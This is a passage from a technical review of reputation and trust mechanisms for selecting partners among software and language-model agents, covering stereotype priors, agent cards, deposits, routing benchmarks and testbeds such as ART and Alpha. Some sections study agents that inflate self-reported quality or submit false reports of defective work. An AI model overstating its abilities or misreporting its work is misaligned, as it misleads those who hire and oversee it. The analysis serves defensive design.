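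Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment*, show how a stereotype can fit into the beta score. If a is the success rate that the stereotype predicts, the score after s successes and f failures is

(s + 2a) / (s + f + 2).

With a = 0.5, this is the ordinary beta score. The stereotype carries the weight of two jobs, so if a is 0.9, a newcomer starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.60 after one failure.

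*Trust beyond reputation* proposes StereoTrust, a model that sorts an agent's past partners into groups that may overlap. In its example, an agent judging an unknown reviewer of a jazz album expects a better review if the reviewer has mostly written about audio equipment than if the reviewer has mostly written about video games. In tests on data from Epinions, StereoTrust compared favourably with existing trust models, some of which used more complete records. Its estimates became more accurate when it also used other agents' past behaviour to split each group into honest and dishonest members.

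In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, Sreenivas and Cohen simulated ten buyers and 250 sellers for 500 rounds to examine when stereotypes help. In each round, every buyer chose from a random set of 25 sellers and received between 0 and 1 point, depending on the seller's quality. A buyer met the same seller only about twice on average. Buyers that used their own experience where they had any, and stereotypes only for unknown sellers, earned 432 points on average. A buyer that knew every seller's quality would have earned 458. Buyers that used only stereotypes earned less than 432, and those that used only their own experience earned the least.

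These results overstate the value of stereotypes, because a seller's quality was an exact function of four visible traits. When Sreenivas and Cohen removed the link between traits and quality, buyers that used stereotypes only as a last resort earned about 12% less. Buyers that always relied on stereotypes earned about 250 points, no more than by choosing at random.

For buyers without stereotypes, the best starting score for an unknown seller was 0.7, although the average quality was 0.5. The higher score probably helped because it made buyers try more new sellers, much like the bonus in the upper-confidence-bound rule.

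### Fairness to newcomers

Stereotyping means judging an agent partly by what other agents have done. Bedewi, Whitaker and colleagues warn in *Modelling stereotyping in cooperation systems* that this can cause unwarranted discrimination and leave agents with reputations that have nothing to do with their own behaviour. Suppose half the agents that run a certain model succeed 95% of the time and the other half 45%. All newcomers with this model would start at the average, 0.70. A choosing agent that requires at least 0.85 would reject them all, so the good ones would have no chance to show it that they are reliable.

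Stereotypes are also unreliable for kinds of agent that the choosing agent rarely hires. Player and Griffiths point out that agents tend to stay with partners they know, so their records cover only a few kinds of agent, but existing stereotype models use these records to judge all newcomers. They propose grouping past partners by visible features and ignoring the stereotype when a newcomer resembles none of the groups. The choosing agent then compares the newcomer with itself. If the two are similar enough, it expects the newcomer to behave as it would. Otherwise, it starts the newcomer at a trust score of 0.5.

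Player and Griffiths added both steps to Burnett and colleagues' decision tree in simulations with 20 choosing agents and 80 candidates. The starting scores became more accurate, and the agents chose better partners. But when agents compare newcomers with themselves, they introduce another bias, since a reliable agent will then prefer newcomers that resemble it.

Shared reputations can also weaken the incentive to behave well. Bedewi and colleagues simulated 100 agents that could help one another at some loss to themselves. Each agent's reputation was the average reputation of its traits, and some agents had only one trait, which they shared. Cooperation declined rapidly once more than about 15 agents shared the same trait. An agent that helped bore the whole loss but shared the credit with the others, so it could do better by letting them maintain the reputation.

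This danger is smaller when the stereotype is only a starting point. In Player and Griffiths' formula, the stereotype accounts for only a tenth of the score after 18 jobs, though a newcomer still has to get those jobs. By contrast, in Bedewi and colleagues' model, agents whose only trait was shared with others never acquired a reputation of their own.

A choosing agent can avoid stereotypes by giving all newcomers the same start. The ranking in *Internet 3.0* (2025) works much like EigenTrust, but every agent receives a small share of trust in each round, so no newcomer's score can be zero. A newcomer still won't be hired if everyone chooses the top-ranked candidate. Chishti and colleagues suggest giving newcomers demonstration tasks, limiting them at first to sandbox tasks where mistakes do no harm, or asking them for a larger deposit that they lose if they perform badly.

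## The view that the record should not decide alone

A record of past work takes time and failed jobs to build, and a new candidate has none. Some designers therefore choose partners by matching tasks to what candidates say they can do, letting candidates decide which tasks to accept, or penalizing candidates that fail.

### Matching tasks to descriptions

In Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data-analysis agent whose card lists the skill "Statistical Analysis", with tags such as "regression" and sample requests such as comparing two groups with a t-test. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), an agent that wants to hire another gets the cards' addresses from a registry or some other source, downloads the cards,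 and puts their text into its language model's input. The model then decides which agent to hire.

Choosing agents by their cards requires no trial jobs, ratings or witnesses, so a newcomer can get work on its first day. The main overhead is reading the cards. However, *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) found that the choices get worse as the catalogue grows.

An agent's description shows what it is for, but not how well it does the work. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, warns that a good match helps locate candidates but cannot prove that they have the skill. Tests of matching can hide this problem. The benchmark in *SSR* (2026) has 1,000 synthetic agent cards and 250 requests, and the right answer to each request is the agent whose card has the requested attributes. A router, the component that assigns tasks, could get a perfect score by picking agents that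 would do the work badly.

In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to assign queries to specialised search agents. They trained it first on labelled examples, then with rewards that depended partly on how relevant the chosen agent's results were. They compared this router with two larger models, Amazon Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose by the query's topic alone. On NDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are in the best possible order, the router scored 0.77 overall, compared with 0.59 and 0.55 for the larger models. The gap was wider on queries that seemed to suit a specialised agent but fell outside its expertise, where the router scored 0.92, compared with 0.54 and 0.49. It also chose in 0.12 seconds, less than a fifth of Nova Lite's time. The larger models had no training for this job, so the labelled examples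 may account for some of the gap. The router also has a cold start problem, because it needs results from an agent before it can learn what that agent does well.

### When candidates rate themselves

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that A2A cards have no field for how often a skill succeeds. A reliable agent and a poor one can publish the same card, so by Akerlof's argument reliability earns nothing extra and agents stop investing in it. The failures are hard to notice because a language model can give a wrong answer fluently and with no sign of doubt. They also compound, so if three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final result is right only 61% of the time.

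Mittal proposes that agents publish their success rates. An agent might give its reliability as 0.91 on a named benchmark, with the date, the sample size and an expiry date. The supporting evidence is essential because anyone can inflate a bare number.

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated routing by bare numbers. Ten agents had true quality levels between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported theirs almost exactly, and three added 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules, and then repeated the comparison on ten reasoning tasks with real Claude models:

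| Rule | Average quality, simulation | Average score out of 10, Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Choose the highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Choose the highest true quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Choosing agents by the quality they claimed for themselves was worse than choosing at random, because every task went to an agent that had inflated its claim. But Prakash tried 36 combinations of the number of agents, the share of dishonest ones and the size of their exaggerations, and self-claims did worse than random choice in only ten. In most of those ten, at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

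The test with Claude models is weak evidence. The dishonest candidate, which claimed the highest quality, was Claude Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. It averaged 0.4 points below random choice, which over ten tasks could easily be luck. Always choosing Claude Sonnet, the best model, did no better than choosing at random, and Sonnet was also the judge. Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), used 30 tasks and three agents and found no significant difference in quality between matching by skill (7.43), random choice (6.95) and routing by more detailed information about each agent (6.80). The detailed information mainly saved time.

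Prakash calls the third rule in the table "attested", meaning that someone trustworthy has verified the quality scores. But the simulation gave the router the true values, so the 0.95 is what perfect verification would achieve. The router also never learned from results. Quality varied by only about 0.05 from job to job, so a router that kept even a short record would have detected an inflated claim after one or two jobs. Prakash's proposal accepts such records as one kind of evidence, alongside third-party certificates and outside benchmarks. Descriptions are therefore most useful for making a shortlist, which the agent can then rank by past performance.

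### Letting candidates decide

A candidate may know more about its own abilities than any customer does. Lygizou and Kalles use this knowledge in CA, short for "Create Assemblies", a model in which the customer does not choose at all:

1. The customer broadcasts the task to nearby candidates, with the quality it wants.
2. Each candidate looks up a weight w between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at this task for this customer. If it has not done the task for this customer, it uses the average of its weights for other customers, or 0.5 if it has never done the task.
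3. A candidate can take the task if w is at least 0.5.
4. The customer rates the work. In the simulations, a success raises w by 0.1 × (1 − w), and a failure lowers it by the same amount.
5. If nobody takes the task, the customer asks again for lower quality.

The rule reacts most slowly when a good candidate turns bad. A new candidate that fails its first job sees its score drop from 0.50 to 0.45 and stops accepting that task. But a candidate with a score of 0.90 drops only to 0.89 after a failure, and falls below 0.5 only after 17 failures in a row with the same customer.

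Lygizou and Kalles (2024), in *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, compared CA with FIRE in a simulated market like the one Huynh and colleagues had used. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, added a rule that fixes the slow reaction. If a candidate's latest job brought the customer no benefit, or did harm, the candidate accepts only requests for poor service until a job goes better. The results were:

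| Conditions | Original CA against FIRE | Improved CA against FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | FIRE ahead for 38 jobs, then CA | CA ahead after the first job |
| Up to 10% of candidates replaced each round | FIRE ahead | CA ahead |
| Up to 30% of candidates replaced each round | Not tested | FIRE ahead |
| Up to 10% of customers replaced each round | CA ahead | CA ahead |
| Each candidate has a 2% chance per round of changing type | FIRE ahead, 3.15 points per job to 2.64 | CA ahead after the first job |

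FIRE loses witnesses when customers leave, whereas CA does not use witnesses. When candidates leave, CA loses what they had learned about themselves, and their replacements have to start from scratch. Neither model is best everywhere, and *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions* (2024) explores how agents could learn when to switch between the two.

CA still uses a record, but the candidate keeps it and can take it to another system. Agents exchange only requests and ratings, so CA avoids the messages that FIRE needs to find witnesses. However, a customer may have to broadcast its request five times and wait after each attempt. The points in the table do not reflect this delay. Lygizou and Kalles have not yet measured how much storage CA needs or how it performs with more agents.

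They also assume that candidates are honest. A dishonest candidate could accept every task, and the customer would have no score to check. Lygizou and Kalles suggest fining such candidates. Without fines, reputation is the safer choice wherever candidates gain from taking work they cannot do.

### Language models that pass questions on

Candidates have less reason to overstate their abilities when one owner trains them all. In *DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a question goes first to the smallest of five language models. Each model either answers or outputs "I don't know", which passes the question to the next larger one, except that the largest always answers.

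Zheng and colleagues first have each model attempt training questions several times, and teach it to pass on those it seldom gets right. They then train it further with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and √(1 − α) for passing, where α is the importance of saving money. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer only if p exceeds √(1 − α). This threshold is 0.89 when accuracy matters most (α = 0.2), 0.71 for a balance (α = 0.5), and 0.45 when cost matters most (α = 0.8).

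They measured utility, which is accuracy minus α times cost, on seven sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense and reading. With α = 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Always the largest model | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| GraphRouter, the best central router | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| DiSRouter | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
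| Smallest model that can answer (ideal) | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

DiSRouter was as accurate as the best central router for about 70% of the cost. Its models also predicted their own ability better than an external model did. One was right 80% of the time about whether it could answer a question, compared with 71% for a separate model of similar size trained to make the same prediction. When Zheng and colleagues removed two of the five models without retraining the rest, utility fell only to 0.60.

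The costs include only the model that finally answers, although a hard question may be refused four times first. Refusals are short, so this omission is probably small, but other ways of measuring a model's confidence can be expensive. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a method in which a small model answers each question ten times and passes it to a large model if the answers vary too much. The variation was a good guide to which questions to pass on. But if the large model costs 12 times as much as the small one and gets 56% of the questions, the average cost is 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7, more than the 12 for always using the large model. At that rate, the method saves money only if the large model costs at least 23 times as much.

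DiSRouter needs no ratings once it is running, because the models learned their limits from training questions with known answers. That training is a record of performance too, and it becomes outdated if the questions change. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, DiSRouter's utility fell to 0.48, still above the best central router's 0.42. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a reputation score that is updated with new results.

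### Deposits and checks

DiSRouter's training makes a wrong answer worse for the model than passing. In an open market, a deposit can have the same effect. Suppose a job pays 10 and takes effort worth 2, and a candidate that fails gets no payment and loses a deposit of 20. If its chance of success is p, its expected profit is 10p − 20(1 − p) − 2, which is positive only if p is above about 0.73. Without the deposit, the job would be worth taking at any p above 0.2. The customer can thus keep out weak candidates without knowing anything about their past. More generally, Mittal states that overclaiming is unprofitable once the agent's expected loss from it exceeds the gain.

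Deposits work only if candidates know their own abilities. An agent that overestimates itself will pay the deposit and fail anyway, and a capable newcomer may not be able to afford one. The customer must also be able to detect failure. If it notices only half of failures, the threshold in the example falls from 0.73 to 0.47, and the deposit has to rise from 20 to 50 to restore it.

Asking a language model to judge the candidate's own report does not solve this. *RAILS* (2026) tested nine models on 30 pairs of reports with identical wording, where one described sound work and the other defective work. No model approved the honest reports more often than the false ones, which was almost inevitable because the texts were the same. A model that rejects every false report may therefore be rejecting every report. When the system required evidence from an independent source, it approved no defective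 work, whichever of the nine models it used. Honest candidates would also have to obtain such evidence.

An independent examiner can test a candidate once and share the result with many customers. Because a candidate could bribe an examiner, Mittal suggests that examiners publish reproducible transcripts of their tests and put down deposits of their own. Customers would also compare the examiners' predictions with how the work turns out, so they would need a record of the examiners. There may be far fewer examiners than candidates, though.

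### Using reputation to decide how much to check

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, combines all these methods with reputation. A customer first looks for candidates with signed credentials for the type of work and checks whether their public reputation meets its standard for the task. It then gives a candidate with a weak reputation only transactions up to a certain value, under supervision, and lets one with a strong reputation work with little interference. For high-stakes work, even a candidate with a good reputation gets access only to what the current task requires, and a person may have to approve that access. A candidate whose reputation suddenly drops loses its permissions immediately.

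The candidate also pays a deposit before starting. The customer has a fixed period to dispute the result and must pay a matching deposit to do so. If they cannot settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money. If the work succeeds, the candidate receives a new signed credential. If a fault is discovered after the period ends, the candidate keeps its deposit but its reputation suffers. Loss of reputation can thus serve as a penalty for failures that are not found in time to affect the deposit, such as hidden faults in software.

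Under the framework, a newcomer can start with limited authority, so a customer need not choose between hiring it outright and rejecting it. But contracts, checks and disputes add overhead, so agents can skip the procedure for short, low-risk tasks with a fairly certain outcome. A good record can also reduce the number of checks. Suppose an undetected failure does $30 of damage and a check that would prevent it costs $3. Checking is worthwhile only if the candidate fails more than one time in ten. A customer with records can check its reliable partners less often, instead of possibly having to check every job. It should still check some of their jobs at random, because a deposit is no deterrent if nobody looks for failures.

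## How selection accuracy and overhead are measured

Huynh and colleagues judged FIRE by the points its users earned per job, Kamvar and colleagues judged EigenTrust by the share of downloads that were fake, and Teacy and colleagues judged TRAVOS by the error in its scores. Their results don't show which of the three finds the best partners, because each study used a different simulation and measure.

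Most designers test a mechanism in a simulation built for it. *Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) points out that the designer's own proposal often comes out best because the simulation emphasises its strengths. For example, FIRE's simulated market had no liars, and TRAVOS's had no candidates that changed their behaviour. Jelenc and colleagues want tests to include conditions that violate a model's own assumptions, as Sreenivas and Cohen did when they removed the link between sellers' visible traits and their quality.

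Results also depend on which systems are compared. SPORAS could not account for the effect of distance in FIRE's market, and TrustFlow was compared only with other versions of itself. An agent that picks partners at random would provide a low reference point, and one that knows every candidate's true success rate would provide a high one. Both are easy to simulate.

Some comparisons involve very little measurement. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, compare eight systems by listing their features and the attacks they should resist. They then test their own design on four buyers and six sellers. In one case, a seller is honest in five deals worth 700 each and cheats in a sixth worth 2,000, and its reputation falls by more than an honest deal had raised it. This result must follow from the formula, which changes reputation more for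 larger deals. But with the constant from their worked example, the large deal counts only 1.3 times as much as a small one, and the case study does not show whether that would deter a seller from cheating.

### What each measure misses

Suppose candidates P, Q, R and S have true success rates of 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. A precise mechanism scores them 0.78, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. A crude one scores them 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. An agent then assigns 100 jobs without updating the scores.

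| Measure | Precise mechanism | Crude mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the scores | 0.055 | 0.275 |
| Rank agreement | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Share of best choices, always hiring the top score | 0% | 100% |
| Regret, always hiring the top score | 20 | 0 |
| Regret, hiring in proportion to score | 23 | 31 |

The precise mechanism has a fifth of the error, but an agent that follows it gives every job to Q and loses 20 successes.

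Rank agreement, in the version that Jelenc and colleagues use, compares the candidates two at a time. If the scores put C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, the agreement among n candidates is

1/2 + (C − D) / (n(n − 1)).

A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives 0, and 0.5 means the scores carry no information about the order. The measure can compare models that use different scales, such as one that outputs scores from 0 to 1 and one that outputs only "good" or "bad". But it counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top. The crude mechanism ranks Q, R and S backwards, which does no harm to an agent that only hires P. The precise mechanism is better for an agent that divides its work in proportion to the scores, because that agent also hires the others.

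The share of best choices ignores the size of a mistake. An agent that always hired the second-best candidate would have a share of zero, though it might lose only one job in a hundred. Regret and utility both account for the size. Jelenc and colleagues define utility as the total quality of the candidates hired, divided by what the best candidate would have delivered. Utility can hide differences in absolute loss. Hiring a candidate with a rate of 0.27 when the best has 0.30 gives a utility of 0.90, and so does hiring one with 0.81 when the best has 0.90, but the second choice loses three times as many jobs.

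Utility also depends on how long the test runs, because exploration lowers it much more in a short test than in a long one. In an example by Jelenc and colleagues, five candidates have qualities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The agent tries each once, starting with the worst, and then stays with the best. Its utility is 0.70 after eight jobs and would be 0.98 after a hundred.

Recovery time is the number of jobs or rounds an agent needs to adjust after a candidate's performance changes, and it depends on the direction of the change. In Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths' simulations, agents adjusted much sooner to a candidate that got worse than to one that got better. A fast recovery may mean that the agent overreacts to every failure, so it is a good sign only if regret stays low when candidates aren't changing.

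Overhead is the hardest to compare, because messages, seconds, tokens and fees have no common unit. Jelenc and colleagues count the opinions an agent requests. FIRE needed far fewer ratings than SPORAS, but that count leaves out the messages FIRE's agents exchanged to find witnesses. One solution is to price everything in the same currency and compare the agents' final balances.

### The ART competition

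Fullam, Klos and colleagues (2005), in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, proposed a common test of this kind, in which agents compete as art appraisers. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, describe the 2006 competition, which they won. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. Clients bring paintings to the agents and pay $100 per appraisal. The paintings come from ten eras, and each agent knows some eras better than others.
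2. An agent can pay another agent $1 for reputation information, meaning a number between 0 and 1 that rates a third agent's appraisals.
3. It can pay other agents $10 each for their opinions of a painting. They may lie, or send nothing.
4. It can spend any amount on forming its own opinion.
5. It tells the simulator how much weight to give each opinion, and the simulator combines them into the final appraisal. Agents with more accurate appraisals get more clients in the next round.

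The agent with the most money at the end wins.

An opinion's typical error, as a fraction of the painting's value, is s + 0.5/C, where C is the number of dollars spent on the opinion and s is between 0.1 and 1. Agents that know the painting's era better have a lower s. If s is 0.5, the error is 1.00 for $1, 0.63 for $4 and 0.55 for $10, and no amount of spending reduces it below 0.50. Averaging two such $4 opinions, if they are independent, reduces the error to 0.44. Buying opinions from other agents is therefore worthwhile, provided those agents are honest.

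The winning agent, IAM, always spent $4 on its own opinion. It estimated every other agent's error from that agent's past opinions, and stopped dealing with any agent it judged more than 95% likely to have cheated. It then added outside opinions one at a time, starting with the best, until the next one would reduce the expected variance by less than 15%.

Seventeen agents entered, and the best five played ten final games of 60 rounds each. The average results per game were:

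| Agent | Profit | Share of spending on others' opinions | Share of spending on reputation information | Profit if all opinions had been paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | $131,583 | 59% | 0% | $131,253 |
| Neil | $103,023 | 7% | 1% | $126,113 |
| Frost | $102,577 | 32% | 0% | $78,452 |
| Sabatini | $101,411 | 39% | 0% | $81,344 |
| Joey | $92,479 | 0% | 0% | $113,911 |

IAM bought no reputation information, although its team included designers of both FIRE and TRAVOS, two models built around witness reports. Only Neil spent a noticeable amount on it, about $160 per game. A report cost a hundredth of a client's fee, so price was not the obstacle. Teacy and colleagues explain that with five agents in a game, each could test all the others in every round and soon know them from direct experience. The rules also did not define what the reputation value, a number between 0 and 1, meant,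 so a buyer would have had to work out how each seller calculated it.

IAM's own records were enough for it to choose accurate partners. It received 10,601 accurate opinions from Sabatini and only 270 from Joey, whose opinions were wildly wrong. Teacy and colleagues conclude that reputation information is most valuable where first-hand experience is hard to get and everyone agrees on what a rating means. ART tested neither condition, so its results are weak evidence of how useful witnesses are in large markets.

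The last column of the table comes from an anomaly that Teacy and colleagues found in the competition data. All five finalists had sent more opinions than they were paid for. If buyers had paid for every one, IAM's lead would have shrunk from 28% to 4%, and Frost would have dropped from third place to last. Teacy and colleagues do not claim that these scores are correct, because some of the opinions may have been unsolicited. The final balance therefore depended heavily on payment accounting unrelated to trust.

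Success in ART also depended on business sense. According to Jelenc and colleagues, ART's organisers noted that the most successful competitors had worked more on how to invest their earnings than on their trust models. Pricing everything in dollars makes overhead comparable, but it also means an agent can beat one with a better trust model by investing more skilfully.

### TREET and other simulated markets

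Kerr and Cohen's *TREET* simulates a simple market to test trust models. In each round, buyers receive a shopping list and use the trust model under test to choose sellers. A seller can cheat by keeping the money and not shipping the item. The buyer finds out only later, so a cheat can make several more sales before the first complaint. The main measure compares the sales and profits of honest sellers with those of cheats.

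TREET can test both shared and private scores, and researchers can easily add groups of colluding sellers, which makes it well suited to studying attacks. But its main measure does not show whether buyers found the best of the honest sellers. Kerr and Cohen also had every buyer choose the seller with the highest score, so the results apply to a trust model combined with that rule.

In West and colleagues' simulator for file-sharing networks, every peer uses the trust model under test. Malicious peers use it to find the least trusted peers, so that they can download corrupt files and spread them. A model that is bad at recognising bad peers therefore also weakens the attackers. Jelenc and colleagues object that different models then face attacks of different strength.

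### The Alpha testbed

Few trust models include a rule for using their scores, so whoever tests one usually has to supply the rule. Jelenc and colleagues suspected that the choice of rule could decide the result, and built the Alpha testbed to test this.

Only one agent in the testbed, called Alpha, uses the model under test. Every candidate has a fixed or changing quality between 0 and 1, which Alpha cannot see, and the result of each job is that quality plus random noise. Witnesses follow a script and may report honestly, overstate, understate, answer at random, or report the opposite of the truth. Since no other agent reacts to Alpha, every model receives the same witness reports. The testbed can also choose whom Alpha hires, so that all models learn from the same jobs.

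In the experiment, Alpha chose its own partners from 100 candidates of random quality across 500 jobs. Low-quality candidates were more likely to lie as witnesses, which favors models that assume good workers are honest. Jelenc and colleagues tested five models: EigenTrust, TRAVOS, the beta reputation system, a model by Yu, Singh and Sycara that halves a witness's influence whenever its report turns out wrong, and one by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes that uses four grades from "very bad" to "very good". They tested each model with two rules, always hiring the candidate with the highest score or hiring in proportion to the scores, and averaged 30 runs of each combination.

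| Model | Rank agreement, top score | Utility, top score | Rank agreement, in proportion | Utility, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta reputation system | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| TRAVOS | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust has the lowest utility with one rule and the highest with the other. Changing the rule reverses the order of six of the ten pairs of models.

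The beta reputation system ranks candidates very well when Alpha hires in proportion to their scores, but its utility of 0.56 is close to the 0.5 Alpha would get by picking at random. Its scores start at 0.5 and stay near it, so Alpha hires bad candidates almost as often as good ones. EigenTrust, by contrast, gives nearly all candidates below 0.5 a score of zero, so it cannot rank them, but Alpha almost never hires them.

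Proportional hiring limits the average quality of partners even when scores are perfect. If Alpha knew every candidate's true quality and hired in proportion to it, the average quality of its partners would be (1/3)/(1/2), or about 0.67. EigenTrust reaches 0.71 because its scores exaggerate the difference between good and bad candidates. Much of its advantage therefore comes from how well the scale of its scores suits proportional hiring, rather than from how much information they contain about the candidates.

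The pass mark had an equally large effect. TRAVOS and EigenTrust count only successes and failures, so Jelenc and colleagues had to decide how good a job must be to count as a success. The table uses a pass mark of 0.5. Raising it to 0.75 increased TRAVOS's utility with the top-score rule from 0.78 to 0.96, the highest in the experiment, while its rank agreement stayed at about 0.54. At 0.5, a candidate of quality 0.75 nearly always passes, so its score climbs towards the maximum and Alpha keeps hiring it even though better candidates are available. Raising the mark to 0.75 makes that candidate fail about half the time, so Alpha turns to other candidates.

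Jelenc and colleagues recommend testing a model together with a decision rule only if its designers proposed the two as a package. Otherwise, they would judge the scores alone. This is fair to the models, but it ignores the quality of the partners an agent ends up choosing. TRAVOS with the higher pass mark looks almost useless by rank agreement, though it led Alpha to excellent partners. Testing each model with several decision rules would be more informative. The experiment also covers just one scenario, without newcomers or changes in quality, so its ranking of the five models should not carry much weight. Because only one agent was choosing, the experiment also could not show what happens when many agents choose the same candidate.

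### When measures disagree within one experiment

Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, applied several measures to the same simulated market. Its 1,000 agents, a tenth of them sellers, traded daily for six months. A fifth of the agents were scammers, which made many small purchases from one another to leave good ratings. The shared score weighted each rating by the value of the purchase. In the "healthy" market, an average honest purchase was 100 times as large as a scammer's, so fake ratings carried little weight. In the "unhealthy" market, it was only ten times as large.

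The experiments varied how much of the old score each update kept and what score newcomers started with. F1 measures how well a cut-off of 0.4 separates honest agents from scammers, where 1 is perfect. The correlation is between score and true quality within each product category. "Scam takings" are scammers' earnings as a share of their spending.

| Market | Old score kept | Starting score | F1 | Correlation | Honest spending lost to scams | Scam takings | Average rating |
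|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | no score | – | – | – | 0.06% | 22.2% | 0.55 |
| Healthy | 10% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.03% | 8.3% | 0.58 |
| Healthy | 50% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04% | 12.1% | 0.57 |
| Unhealthy | no score | – | – | – | 0.06% | 2.2% | 0.55 |
| Unhealthy | 10% | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.28% | 36.5% | 0.56 |
| Unhealthy | 50% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.08% | 2.2% | 0.58 |
| Unhealthy | 50% | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.08% | 2.2% | 0.58 |

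For the healthy market, Kolonin and colleagues pick the third row as the best setting, and it clearly has the best F1 and correlation. But with the second row's setting, where the score had almost no correlation with quality, scammers took less and customers were slightly happier. The differences in money and ratings are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the third row's much better correlation helped anyone. Likewise, the last two rows have correlations of 0.01 and 0.82 but identical results for customers.

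The fifth row is more worrying because honest customers lost about 20 times as much to scammers as they did with no score, even though the average rating rose from 0.55 to 0.56. The loss was still little more than 1% of spending, so slightly better purchases elsewhere could outweigh it in the average. Someone who reported only customer satisfaction would have recommended this setting, which made scamming far more lucrative.

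Scam takings cannot be compared between markets. Without a score, honest customers lost 0.06% in both markets, but takings were 22.2% in the healthy market and 2.2% in the other because scammers in the healthy market spent much less.

The decision rule also affected losses in a second set of runs in the unhealthy market. Customers who always chose the top-rated seller lost 0.09% of their spending to scams, while those who chose at random among sellers above a threshold lost 1.05%. The random rule led to greater losses even though its F1 was higher and the average rating was 0.59 in both cases.

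### Tests with language-model agents

Tests of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026, such as those of RAPS and DiSRouter, mostly report task accuracy and the time, money or tokens used. Task accuracy matters to users, but it is an insensitive measure of how well a system chooses partners. Suppose one agent answers 95% of questions correctly and another 90%, and a router has to choose between them for 153 questions, the number in the main RAPS test. Always choosing the better agent would raise accuracy by only 5 points over always choosing the worse one. Two such runs would differ by about 3 points through luck alone, so the test could easily miss the difference between a perfect router and the worst possible one. Counting how often the router chose each agent would show that difference clearly.

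Some recent tests measure how good the choice of partner was. Xia and Wang calculated regret for each skill, and Zheng and colleagues compared DiSRouter with an ideal router. They could do this because they knew how every candidate would have done on every task. In ordinary use, only the chosen candidate runs, so nobody knows whether another would have done better. Running all the candidates on a random sample of tasks would give an estimate. With five candidates and a sample of one task in twenty, this adds four runs per twenty tasks, an overhead of 20% if all runs use the same resources.

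Measuring selection accuracy also requires deciding which answers are right. A program can check the answers to AppWorld's tasks, but many tests use a language model as the judge. In Prakash's test with Claude models, the judge was also one of the candidates.

Reported times and costs can also be incomplete, as they were for RAPS and DiSRouter. A researcher could isolate the overhead of scoring by rerunning the system with scoring switched off and partners chosen at random, then comparing the times and costs of the two runs.

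There appears to be no shared benchmark for reputation among language-model agents. The synthetic agent cards in *SSR* test only whether a router can match requests to descriptions. The AppWorld results that Xia and Wang used come closer to one, because every agent attempted the same tasks. Researchers can replay any selection rule on such data and calculate its regret exactly, without running any models. But the data contain no witnesses, and the candidates cannot change or react to being hired. Researchers could add scripted witnesses, both honest and lying, as the Alpha testbed does, but they would have to run candidates live for them to react.

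## How much evidence is worth its cost

Every trial job, witness report and rating takes money or time. An agent that collects too few picks poor partners, but collecting too many takes more money or time than a better partner is worth.

### Trials needed to rank two candidates

Let two candidates have true success rates p and q, with a gap of Δ = p − q. An agent gives each of them n trial jobs and picks the one with more successes, tossing a coin if they tie. On average the observed rates differ by Δ, but luck also affects the difference, which has a standard deviation of

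√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n).

Unless n is very small, the difference roughly follows a normal distribution. It therefore falls on the right side of zero 95% of the time if Δ is 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

n = 1.645² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / Δ².

For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 2.71 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 68 trials with each candidate.

| True success rates | Gap | Trials with each for a 95% chance of the right order |
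|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | 68 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.05 | 235 |
| 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.01 | 5,080 |

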